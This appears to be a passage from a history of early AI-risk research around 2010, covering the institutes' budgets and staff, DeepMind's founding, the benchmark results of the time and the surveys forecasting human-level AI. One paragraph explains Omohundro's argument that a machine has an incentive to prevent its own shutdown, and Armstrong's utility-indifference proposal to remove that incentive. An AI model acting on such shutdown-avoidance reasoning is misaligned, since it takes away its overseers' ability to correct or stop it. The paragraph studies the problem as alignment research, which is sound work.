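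*LessWrong* readers estimated FHI's salaries at only about £180,000 and tried to work out where the rest of its money went. Others explained that the university charged for facilities and that FHI also paid for pensions, travel and conferences. Employing a junior researcher at Oxford for two years cost roughly $200,000 in total. The Singularity Institute paid Salamon $36,000 a year, and de Blanc received a stipend of $18,000 a year plus food and lodging. In return for the higher cost, FHI's staff had the prestige of a university affiliation. In the period the post compared, they gave 95 invited lectures and conference talks and advised 23 groups or events, including the British Home Office and the World Economic Forum.

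Very little of this was about AI. FHI listed three events it had organised between 2008 and 2010, two about drugs and other ways of improving thought and one about governing a turbulent world. The 22 journal articles it highlighted had 59 citations in total, 39 of them to a single article on enhancing human thinking. Sandberg writes that FHI's members had worried about AI for years, but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research".

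That began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book about existential risks. The chapter on AI kept growing, and he eventually made it a separate book. In January 2011 he circulated an early manuscript at FHI's first conference devoted to AI. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012. In November 2012 its full-time research team reached seven, its largest size yet, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

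Armstrong had already written a report for FHI called "Utility Indifference" in 2010, which appears in *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*. It was one of the first attempts to solve the problem Omohundro had described, that a machine has reason to stop people from switching it off. By Omohundro's calculation, a precaution is worthwhile when the amount by which it lowers the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value *V* of staying on, exceeds its cost: (*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*. Armstrong proposed changing the machine's goal so that an unwanted event, such as shutdown, earns it a reward equal to what it expects to lose. Shutdown then has the same value as continuing, and the condition becomes

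(*p* − *q*)(*V* − *V*) > *c*,

which is never true if the precaution costs anything. The machine has no reason to resist. But it also has no reason to keep the switch in working order, or to stop someone from pressing it by accident. The designers must also be able to specify the event precisely and put the reward into the machine's goal, which nobody could yet do for a system of any power.

### Scholars outside the two institutes

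A few other academics and engineers worked on related questions without a salary from either institute. Omohundro ran his own company, Self-Aware Systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was beginning to write about how to confine a dangerous AI. Both appear in AI Watch, Issa Rice's website tracking people and organisations connected with AI safety. It also lists Hanson, though by 2010 he was an economist interested in the subject rather than a full-time researcher on it.

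Some scholars found the Singularity Institute's work useful without joining it. A comment in the *LessWrong* discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* gives several examples. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue University, named three inspirations for his doctoral dissertation: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Nick Beckstead, a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, said that talking to the institute's staff had greatly helped his work on existential risk. But according to the same comment, such people were a minority, and nobody on the institute's staff had a doctorate.

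### DeepMind

In 2010 Shane Legg, who had disputed Yudkowsky's plan to solve friendliness first, co-founded DeepMind in London to build general AI. His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur.

DeepMind's founders needed an investor who would take their idea seriously. According to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit. In his talk there in the summer of 2010, he said that AI researchers should study the brain's software more than its hardware. Recent research suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he thought an AI should do something similar. His opening slide had a small DeepMind logo, which was the company's first public appearance.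 He had come mainly to get a minute with Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's early backers.

Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Thiel and that his ideas had inspired one of its founders. This fits the story about the Summit, because Yudkowsky's institute ran the event and Thiel was its largest donor. The title claims more than the evidence supports, since Legg had already written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and he and Hassabis wanted to build general AI before either approached Thiel. Without the introduction, they would probably have looked for money elsewhere, though few other investors in 2010 took the idea seriously.

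Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, invested in the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Later accounts sometimes name him alongside Thiel as an initial funder, which he corrected in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

The community helped to start DeepMind, though the company's founders shared only part of the community's outlook. They agreed that machines might one day far surpass people, and Legg took the danger seriously. Hassabis also spoke at FHI's AI conference in January 2011. But the company existed to build general AI, which might make advanced AI arrive sooner, and Yudkowsky thought nobody should build general AI before solving friendliness.

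### The count

The total depends on who is counted. The narrow count below includes only people who received a salary, stipend or free board and whose main work was research or writing on AI risk. The wide count adds support staff, people at FHI who spent part of their time on AI, and four people elsewhere who did some work on the subject. Both counts exclude donors, *LessWrong* readers, and unpaid associates with only a passing interest. The figures are for the end of 2010 and the first months of 2011.

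| Group | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, salaried | 2 | 4 |
| Singularity Institute, stipend or board | 3 | 9 |
| FHI | 1 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 20 |

The six in the narrow count are Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman, de Blanc, Rayhawk and Bostrom. Even six is slightly high, because Yudkowsky was mostly writing about rationality and Bostrom was also running an institute. The wide count adds Vassar, Willey and Murray at the Singularity Institute, Sandberg and Armstrong at FHI, and Hanson, Omohundro, Yampolskiy and Legg elsewhere. It also includes about five fellows not named in the interview.

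The number of unnamed fellows is the least certain figure. The programme cost $15,000 a month, including $4,500 for the three known stipends. If the remaining $10,500 paid for food, rent and flights at $1,000 to $1,500 a person, it supported seven to ten people. Shulman and the three with stipends were probably among them, which leaves three to six others. The list of 27 fellows gives a similar estimate. If each had stayed for the full three months at some point between June 2009 and December 2010, an average of about four would have been there at a time. Most stays were probably shorter, but a few people, such as Blume, stayed much longer.

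A looser counting rule would give a much larger number. Rice's website records 174 positions that began in 2010 and 129 in 2009. But it also includes university posts and jobs at organisations that took up AI safety only later, and about nine-tenths of all its entries don't record whether the work was related to safety. *LessWrong* had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, but many had probably arrived through a search engine and read a single page. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people cared about AI risk, and no evidence of how many worked on it.

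The budget is easier to estimate than the headcount. Excluding the Summit, the Singularity Institute spent about $486,000 in 2010. If a tenth of FHI's $711,000 budget went to AI, the two together spent about $560,000 a year on it. If half of FHI's budget did, and we count all of the Singularity Institute's spending, including the Summit, the total was about $1 million. The true figure was probably nearer the lower end, because FHI had yet to hire anyone specifically for AI safety, and the Singularity Institute spent some of its money on books and courses on rationality.

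Nobody kept a register of AI researchers in 2010, so any comparison with the rest of the field is rough. NIPS, one of the field's large conferences, received more than a thousand submissions that year. If the world had 5,000 active AI researchers, which is probably too low, the wide count would be 0.4% of them and the narrow count about 0.1%. Most people in either count had not trained as AI researchers. Bostrom was a philosopher, Hanson was an economist, and Yudkowsky was self-taught.

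## What AI systems could and could not do in 2010

Few AI researchers in 2010 had read Omohundro or Yudkowsky, but all of them knew how well their own programs worked. A typical program could do only one job, and usually did it worse than a person. Researchers compared programs on shared tests, and the scores were the best evidence at the time of how much machines still had to improve. Many of these scores survive, though later systems have far surpassed them.

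### Naming what is in a photograph

The first ImageNet challenge took place in 2010. The organisers collected 1,461,406 photographs and paid people online to label each with one of 1,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). PASCAL, the standard contest until then, had 19,737 photographs and 20 categories that year. Even so, the ImageNet organisers billed their challenge as a "taster competition" alongside PASCAL (ImageNet, 2010).

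A photograph might show several things but had only one official label, so each program could make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong:

error = (1/*N*) Σ *e*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of test photographs, and *e*ᵢ is 0 if the official label is among the guesses for photograph *i* and 1 if it isn't. Guessing at random gives an error of 99.5%.

The winning team, from the electronics company NEC and two American universities, had an error rate of 28.2%. Xerox came second with 33.6%, and the middle team of the eleven had 58.3%. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The winning error rate fell below that in 2015 and reached 2.25% in 2017.

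NEC's program first described each small patch of a photograph in two ways, both designed by hand. SIFT records the directions in which brightness changes around a point, and local binary patterns record which neighbouring pixels are brighter than the central one. The program summarised all the patches as a long list of numbers and passed it to a support vector machine (SVM), a method that learns a boundary between categories from labelled examples. People had therefore chosen in advance which features of a picture the program could use, and most of what it learned was how to sort pictures by those features.

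The test measured only whether a program could name the objects in a picture. A program could score well without being able to locate a hammer in the picture, identify who was holding it or explain what hammers are for.

### Speech and translation

A standard test of speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers on a set topic. Researchers compared a program's transcript with a human one and counted the wrong words (*S*), missing words (*D*) and added words (*I*). The word error rate is

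(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of words actually spoken.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier results in transcribing telephone conversations. A good program had a word error rate of 43% in 1995. The best rate fell to 19.3% in 2000 and, when the older methods were at their height in 2004, to 15.2%, or about one error for every seven words. The estimated rate for people was 4%. The recordings changed between evaluations, so the figures show only the rough trend. Those programs ran in laboratories. Each user usually had to train commercial dictation software before using it, and automated telephone lines accepted only a small vocabulary or a few fixed phrases.

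In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published an essay about the "unrecognized death" of speech recognition. According to Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010), he argued that accuracy had reached 80% in 2001 and then levelled off, while people managed about 98%. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* called his analysis thorough but disputed his conclusion that the technology was dead. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay "poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. Fortner's date for the plateau was wrong for the Switchboard benchmark, where the best error rate fell by about a fifth between 2000 and 2004. But he was right that machines still made several times as many mistakes as people.

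In July 2010, 33 research groups entered an annual contest for translation programs, which translated news stories between English and Czech, French, German or Spanish. To test how understandable the results were, the organisers had one person correct a machine's sentence without seeing the original or any other translation. A second person then judged whether the corrected version was fluent and had the right meaning. One sentence for correction read, "The deserted tracks are not putting down problem only at the exploitants of skilift."

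*WMT 10 Shared Tasks* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010) reported how well machine translation systems performed. From French to English, judges accepted 58% of the best single system's sentences after a person had corrected them, against 91% for a professional translation corrected in the same way. From English to Spanish, the figures were 58% and 83%. The samples were small. The best German-to-English system scored 80%, but judges had assessed only ten of its sentences. The scores also overstated the quality of the raw machine output, because they measured how much meaning survived after a person had repaired the grammar.

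### Go and *Jeopardy!*

After Deep Blue's victory at chess, many researchers turned to the board game Go. A chess program looks ahead by trying each possible move, each reply and so on. With *w* possible moves at each turn, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *w*ᵈ positions. A typical chess position has about 35 possible moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions. Go has about 250 possible moves, so the same search covers nearly 4 billion positions. Writing a rule for judging who is winning a half-finished game is also much harder in Go.

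According to *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers avoided both problems by having programs finish the game many times with random moves and seeing who won. In 2003 Bouzy and Helmstetter showed that this produced reasonable play without a hand-written rule for judging positions. In 2006 other researchers combined it with a search that spends more time on the moves that have done best so far. Crazy Stone and MoGo, two of the first programs to use this method, were immediately successful.

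Amateur Go players rise through the kyu grades, counted downwards to 1, and then through the dan grades, counted upwards. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) rates the programs of 2006 as generally weaker than 6 kyu, the level of a casual club player, and those of 2015 at up to about 6 dan. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional after starting with nine extra stones, a very large handicap. By 2010 the best programs had reached the lower dan grades. They were improving quickly, but professionals were still far stronger. Before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many people had thought such a win was a decade or more away.

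IBM was working on Watson, a program that played *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz whose clues are full of puns and indirect hints. Watson received each clue as text because it could neither hear nor see. It used more than a hundred techniques to analyse the clue, find possible answers in a large stored library and score them. A formula learned from old games combined the scores into a level of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer if this was high enough.

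In 2010 IBM's Watson was still an unfinished research project. It won most of its practice games against past champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!, but had not yet played in public. In February 2011 it beat the show's two most successful players on television, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. The result weakened any claim made in 2010 that computers couldn't cope with open-ended questions in ordinary English. But Watson also answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM had built it for a single quiz, and it had no general knowledge of the world to rule out that mistake.

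### Cars and robots

Stanley, Thrun's desert-race winner, could steer around obstacles its sensors detected but couldn't recognise what they were. Thrun described it as driving around "blind", according to Selman. In 2007 six driverless cars finished a race among other vehicles on the streets of a disused air base. In October 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with occasional help from a person, and 1,000 miles without any.

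The announcement surprised many people who thought driverless cars were decades away. The mileage was a poor measure of the cars' ability because Google chose the routes, surveyed them in advance and didn't publish how often its drivers had taken over. The figures show that a car could handle ordinary traffic on a road Google had already mapped, but not whether it could handle an unfamiliar road in the snow.

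Household robots were much less capable. In 2010 a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels it had never seen before, taking about 25 minutes per towel. This impressed specialists because robots had struggled with cloth, which has no fixed shape.

### Why general ability seemed out of reach

None of these systems was much use for another's task. NEC's descriptions of brightness were useless for speech, and a better SIFT would not have improved Watson. Teams of specialists built each system, often over many years, and for each new task they had to collect new examples and choose again which features of the data the program should use. Labelled examples were scarce in many areas. Researchers using Caltech 101, one of the first standard image collections, usually trained their programs on 15 to 30 pictures per category.

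In translation and speech recognition, statistics from large collections of data had beaten rules written by experts. An IBM speech researcher joked, "Every time I fire a linguist my system improves." One translation contest supplied 50 million words of European Parliament proceedings and 200 million words of United Nations documents in some language pairs, which people had already translated for other reasons. Speech researchers had about 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone calls. But translation researchers still trained a separate system for each pair of languages, and speech researchers still used separate models for sounds and for word order.

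According to Selman, poor perception stood in the way of combining existing AI methods into a general intelligence. Researchers had developed good methods for planning, reasoning and search, but these methods needed a description of the scene from another source. Robots, he recalled, "could not really see or hear anything". A planner could work out how to clear a table if someone typed in a list of the objects on it, but no vision program could reliably produce the list.

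Errors also compound when one program depends on another. The winning ImageNet entry in 2010 got 72% of pictures right when allowed five guesses for each. If a robot recognised objects with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would correctly recognise all the objects in a five-object task only 19% of the time (0.72⁵). A robot must usually act on a single guess, so its success rate would be lower still.

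The contests gave researchers little reason to look for a general method. A program that learned to see, translate and play Go would have won nothing if it did each a little worse than the specialists' programs. The lack of such programs therefore reflects both what researchers tried to build and what was possible. Researchers couldn't separate these two causes from the results alone, and it was reasonable to conclude that nobody knew how to build a general machine.

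### Neural networks out of favour

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Back-propagation, the standard training method since the 1980s, works backwards from the network's error to calculate how each weight should change to reduce that error. Networks with many layers, called "deep" networks, were attractive because they might learn useful features from pictures or sounds, without the need for hand-designed features such as SIFT.

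Deep networks were hard to train. The correction that back-propagation sends towards the first layer tends to shrink at every step. If each layer reduces it to a quarter, only 1/262,144 of it (1/4⁹) is left after nine layers, and the earliest layers barely learn. SVMs avoided this difficulty and had a clear mathematical theory. Training them always led to the same best solution, and they worked well with a few thousand examples. In speech recognition, networks had shown promise in the 1980s, but rival statistical models overtook them once researchers found better ways to train those models. Dong Yu of Microsoft said it "all came down to performance" (Chang, 2011, *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*).

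Four research groups had kept working on neural networks. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov in Toronto showed that a deep network could learn if they first trained it one layer at a time on unlabelled data and then adjusted all the layers together with back-propagation. In *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, Dahl (2011) credits this result with reviving interest in deeper networks. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal extended the method to other kinds of network, and in 2010 traced part of the difficulty of training deep networks to their initial weights.

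Yann LeCun's group in New York worked on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and so have far fewer weights to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland used networks with a form of memory, which won three international contests for reading connected handwriting in 2009. The results are hard to dispute because only the organisers had seen the test examples. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) lists these as the first official contests won by deep learning, though as one of the winners he had an interest in claiming the first win.

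These successes did little to change most researchers' minds. The 2010 ImageNet results included a short description of each entry, and only one team, which finished last, mentioned a neural network. It had used the network only to shorten a list of hand-designed features, so its failure is weak evidence about deep networks. Nobody had entered a large neural network that learned directly from the pictures.

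The first striking result with graphics cards came in March 2010, also from Schmidhuber's group. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once, which is what training a neural network requires. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained an ordinary deep network, without convolution or layer-by-layer preparation, on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They stretched and rotated the 60,000 training images slightly before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had 12.11 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on a single gaming card. An ordinary processor, about 40 times slower, would have taken more than six months.

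The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%. Cireşan and colleagues called this "significantly better", but the difference was four digits. Most researchers also regarded digit recognition as nearly solved, since banks and post offices already used programs for it. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several networks. Someone who worked on photographs could reasonably have questioned whether these results were relevant to recognizing objects in them. The more important finding was that a method from the 1980s, which many people thought didn't work for deep networks, worked mainly because computers had become faster.

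### Comparing computers with brains

People who expected human-level AI within a few decades mostly based their forecasts on the growth of computing power. They estimated how many operations the brain carries out each second, then projected when an affordable computer would match that rate.

In 1998, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, the part of the eye that detects edges and movement. Robot vision programs needed about a billion operations a second to do similar work. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that it performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil's usual figure was 10¹⁶. In their 2008 plan for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating when each neuron fires would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, and simulating the electrical activity within each cell would take 10²².

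The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.57 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table compares that speed with these estimates. The last column is based on the assumption that $1,000 bought 10¹² operations a second in 2010, roughly the peak speed of a good graphics card, and that this figure would grow a hundredfold each decade. That growth rate is the low end of the range Cireşan and colleagues gave, which was 100 to 1,000 times per decade.

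| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Tianhe-1A as a share of one brain | Year when $1,000 buys one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 26 brains | 2020 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | about a quarter | 2030 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1/390 | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, activity within cells | 10²² | 1/3,900,000 | 2060 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, but the dates differ by only 40 years. Believers found the trend so convincing because they didn't need to know in detail how the brain worked. Under steady exponential growth, even an enormous mistake about it would shift the date by only a few decades. Moravec was more cautious than his own figure implies. In 2009 he expected a $1,000 computer equal to the brain in 20 to 30 years, according to Muehlhauser.

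Besides matching the brain's speed, a machine must also learn. Training the digit network took more than 10¹⁵ changes to its weights. If each change took about six operations, including the work of finding the error, the training run used roughly 10¹⁶ operations. A brain does that much in 100 seconds by Moravec's estimate, and in one second by Kurzweil's. A person's first 20 years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so even by Moravec's lower estimate the brain carries out about 6 × 10²² operations in that time, six million times as many as the training run. A machine that needed as much computation to learn as a person does would therefore have been far beyond any AI laboratory's budget in 2010. Tianhe-1A could have done the work in about nine months if Moravec was right, or 78 years if Kurzweil was.

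But nobody had a program that could have produced an educated mind from nine months of computing on Tianhe-1A. This was the sceptics' main reply, and Chalmers agreed with it. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser spoke to also expected software to be the bottleneck. His example was the honeybee. Computers had probably matched its brain's processing power for some time, yet no engineer could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors, found its own energy and worked with others to build a home.

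People who expected superintelligence soon gave several reasons why progress could speed up. Moravec thought that AI had progressed slowly because researchers had used computers no more powerful than an insect's nervous system, and that abilities would appear once the machines were fast enough. Kurzweil expected better brain scans to reveal the missing algorithms. Legg thought that when many researchers could afford to test brain-like designs on powerful computers, one of them would probably find a design that worked.

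The sceptics were right that computing power alone could not show when superintelligence would arrive. Muehlhauser noted that whenever he had seen these forecasts adjusted for the difficulty of software, the adjustment seemed to be based on intuition. But many sceptics also assumed that existing learning methods would stay weak on much faster machines. Nobody had previously been able to run the experiments needed to test that assumption, and the first results were coming in by 2010.

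### Signs of faster progress

Cireşan and colleagues had trained networks of several sizes in the same way. The smallest, with 1.34 million weights, had an error rate of 0.49%. Networks with 3.26 million, 6.69 million and 12.11 million weights reached 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35%. They concluded that "ongoing hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected the most successful future methods to combine both. The evidence was thin because the largest of these networks made only 14 fewer mistakes than the smallest, and a fifth network with nine hidden layers did worse than expected for its size. But the experiment tested Moravec's idea directly, and the results were consistent with it.

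Speech recognition provided stronger evidence. In June 2010, a month after Fortner's essay, George Dahl, a student from Toronto, began an internship at Microsoft. Speech programs divide sounds into thousands of fragments called senones, and researchers had commonly assumed that a neural network could not handle so many. Dahl, Yu and two colleagues trained a deep network to recognise senones directly, using GPUs to speed up the work. On spoken internet searches, the network made 16% fewer errors than the best conventional system.

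Yu presented the work inside Microsoft that October, and his colleague Frank Seide joined him in trying it on telephone calls. They trained networks with up to 66 million connections on more than 300 hours of speech, which took about 20 days. Seide had hoped for an improvement of 16 to 20%. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, an improvement of about a third. These results aren't directly comparable with IBM's 15.2% in 2004, because the Microsoft team used different recordings and a simpler system that made a single pass and did not adapt to each speaker. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), also from Microsoft, reported an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM's researchers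 measured the human rate as 5.1%, so it was still disputed whether machines had matched people.

By the end of 2010, deep networks had won handwriting contests, set a record on digits and beaten the best conventional system for voice search. Each network still needed its own training data, and none could plan or hold a conversation, so the results were better evidence that machines would soon recognize images and speech than that they would soon think. But the same basic method had worked on all three problems, which no hand-designed feature could do.

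Hardly anyone could have put this evidence together, because the results belonged to separate research communities and Microsoft's work on telephone calls did not appear at a conference until August 2011. Selman later said that AI researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning and that many of them had moved away from neural networks. He thought the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and he counted this as evidence for Moravec's view. For most vision researchers, the turning point came only in 2012, when a large network from Hinton's group cut the ImageNet error to 16.4%.

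## When people expected human-level AI: the surveys of 2005–2013

After Michie's poll of 1972, nobody seems to have surveyed opinion on human-level AI for more than thirty years. Then at least eight pollsters did between 2005 and 2013. Those who asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% got median answers between 2035 and 2050, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). These dates are surprisingly early for a field that had largely given up on general intelligence, partly because many respondents had a special interest in the subject.

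### Eight polls

The first three pollsters asked respondents for a single date. In 2005 William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the US National Science Foundation, polled 26 contributors to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might combine. Few of them worked in AI. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, the conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, asked the audience multiple-choice questions, which they answered on wireless voting devices. In 2007 Bruce Klein, a futurist connected with the Singularity Institute, ran an online poll and received 888 answers from "friends". AI Impacts could not identify these respondents any further.

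Later pollsters usually asked for the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The spread between these years shows how uncertain a respondent was. Someone who answered 2028, 2050 and 2150 in 2011 thought there was a 10% chance of human-level AI within 17 years and a 10% chance that it would take more than 139.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011) reported the views of people at the 2009 AGI conference. Sandberg and Bostrom polled the guests at FHI's conference on AI in January 2011 for their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). Alexander Kruel, a *LessWrong* contributor, emailed experts in 2011 and 2012 and published their replies. The largest of these efforts was by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016)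 gives the results for each group. In 2012, Hanson began asking AI researchers about their progress, but he didn't ask them for dates.

| Poll | Event or quantity in question | Replies (response rate) | Median year for a 10% / 50% / 90% chance, or other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 26 (unknown) | Single date: 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 (unknown) | 41% "more than 50 years", 41% "never" |
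| Klein, 2007 | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | 888 (unknown) | Single date: 2030–2050 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | AI that passes the Turing test | 21 (unknown) | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | AI that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 (about 41%) | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 20 full answers from 37 people | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 |
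| Hanson, from 2012 | Share of the distance to human level covered in 20 years | About 10 (unknown) | Mostly 5–10% |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 43 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | Same | 72 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | Same | 26 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 |
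| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most-cited AI authors | Same | 29 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | Same | 170 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom excluded anyone who answered "never" when they calculated these medians. Only seven of the 170 respondents gave that answer for the 50% date, too few to matter, but 28 gave it for the 90% date. If those 28 are counted as later than any year, the median moves to about the 60th percentile of the people who gave a date, which is somewhat later than 2075.

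### Different machines, different answers

Each survey used a different definition of human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's required scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. A machine could have met Kruel's definition without any social skills, which may be one reason his survey's median date was 15 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it put people off, and wrote about "most human professions" and "a typical human" instead. One expert replied that he couldn't say what a typical human was, though they persuaded him to answer.

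The AI@50 poll shows how much the wording mattered. One question, about "every other aspect of human intelligence", echoed the proposal for the 1956 workshop. Of the 123 people who answered it, only 23 (19%) expected success within 50 years, and 50 (41%) said it would never come. The same audience also answered a question about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 who answered, 51 (46%) said within 50 years, and only 15 (14%) said never. Understanding how to build something is easier than building it, but this hardly explains such a large drop in "never" answers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people took the first question to be partly about consciousness. Someone who thinks a machine could do all of a person's work but never feel anything might well have answered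 "never".

At the AGI conference, Baum and colleagues asked participants when AI would reach several milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing third-grade exams, 2040 for passing the Turing test, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, participants disagreed about the order of the milestones, except that they agreed superhuman AI would not come before the others. Imagining an extra $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error) changed their dates by only a few years. Many doubted that huge sums would help, especially if the money went to only a few approaches.

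### Who attended and who replied

People who go to an AGI conference are likely to think AGI is possible and worth working on. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect them to be too optimistic: optimists are more likely to enter the field, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers had thought more about the question than almost anyone else, so their bias and their expertise are hard to separate.

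The same difficulty affects most of the other polls. Of the 35 respondents at FHI's conference, 8 worked in AI or robotics, 8 in other areas of computer science or engineering, and 6 in philosophy. The rest came from business and other fields, including literature and physics. On average, they rated their earlier interest in the subject close to "minor research focus". Sandberg and Bostrom warned that several guests had come in groups that probably shared the same opinions, and advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt". Roughly half of Kruel's interviewees who gave dates worked on AGI.

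The AI@50 audience was probably more sceptical than these groups, though not necessarily more expert. Many leading researchers attended, but so did several dozen graduate students and young researchers whose places DARPA had paid for, and nobody recorded who gave which of the 123 answers.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups. Two had attended conferences organised by Müller or FHI, so they knew who was asking, and their response rates were much higher than those of the other two. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, or 42%, so the overall median of 2040 depends heavily on AGI enthusiasts. The medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The total of 170 also counts some people twice because they belonged to two groups.

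The groups also disagreed about how people would build human-level AI. In the AGI group, 46% considered whole brain emulation a promising route, but none of the most-cited authors did. Respondents could choose several approaches. Across all four groups, they most often chose cognitive science (48%), followed by integrated designs and algorithms discovered by neuroscientists (42% each), then artificial neural networks (40%), which ranked ahead of faster hardware and large sets of data. The option "No method will ever contribute to this aim" was ticked by 18%. Only 4% answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, so some respondents apparently gave a date even though they had said that no method would help.

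Muehlhauser thought that only the poll of the 100 most-cited authors avoided the main faults of the others, because its participants were AI scientists, were not mostly AGI enthusiasts, and were chosen by an objective rule. These authors were older and more senior than most academics, and many were American. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, the same as at FHI's conference, which was much more likely to attract people who took the subject seriously. That agreement is the best evidence that enthusiasts were not alone in expecting human-level AI around mid-century, though it rests on only 29 responses from the most-cited authors.

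### The people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI's methods in 1965, gave a keynote lecture at the 2011 conference from which Müller and Bostrom drew their first group. He refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire", saying that any discussion of imminent superintelligence is misguided and "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". If many others declined to respond for the same reason, the published median dates are too early.

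Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether the people who had not replied would have answered differently. They chose 28 of them at random, 11 from Dreyfus's group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from Dreyfus's group expected human-level AI later than that group's median, while the two from the most-cited group expected it sooner than theirs. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers can't settle the matter, and the 25 who still didn't respond may have been the most hostile.

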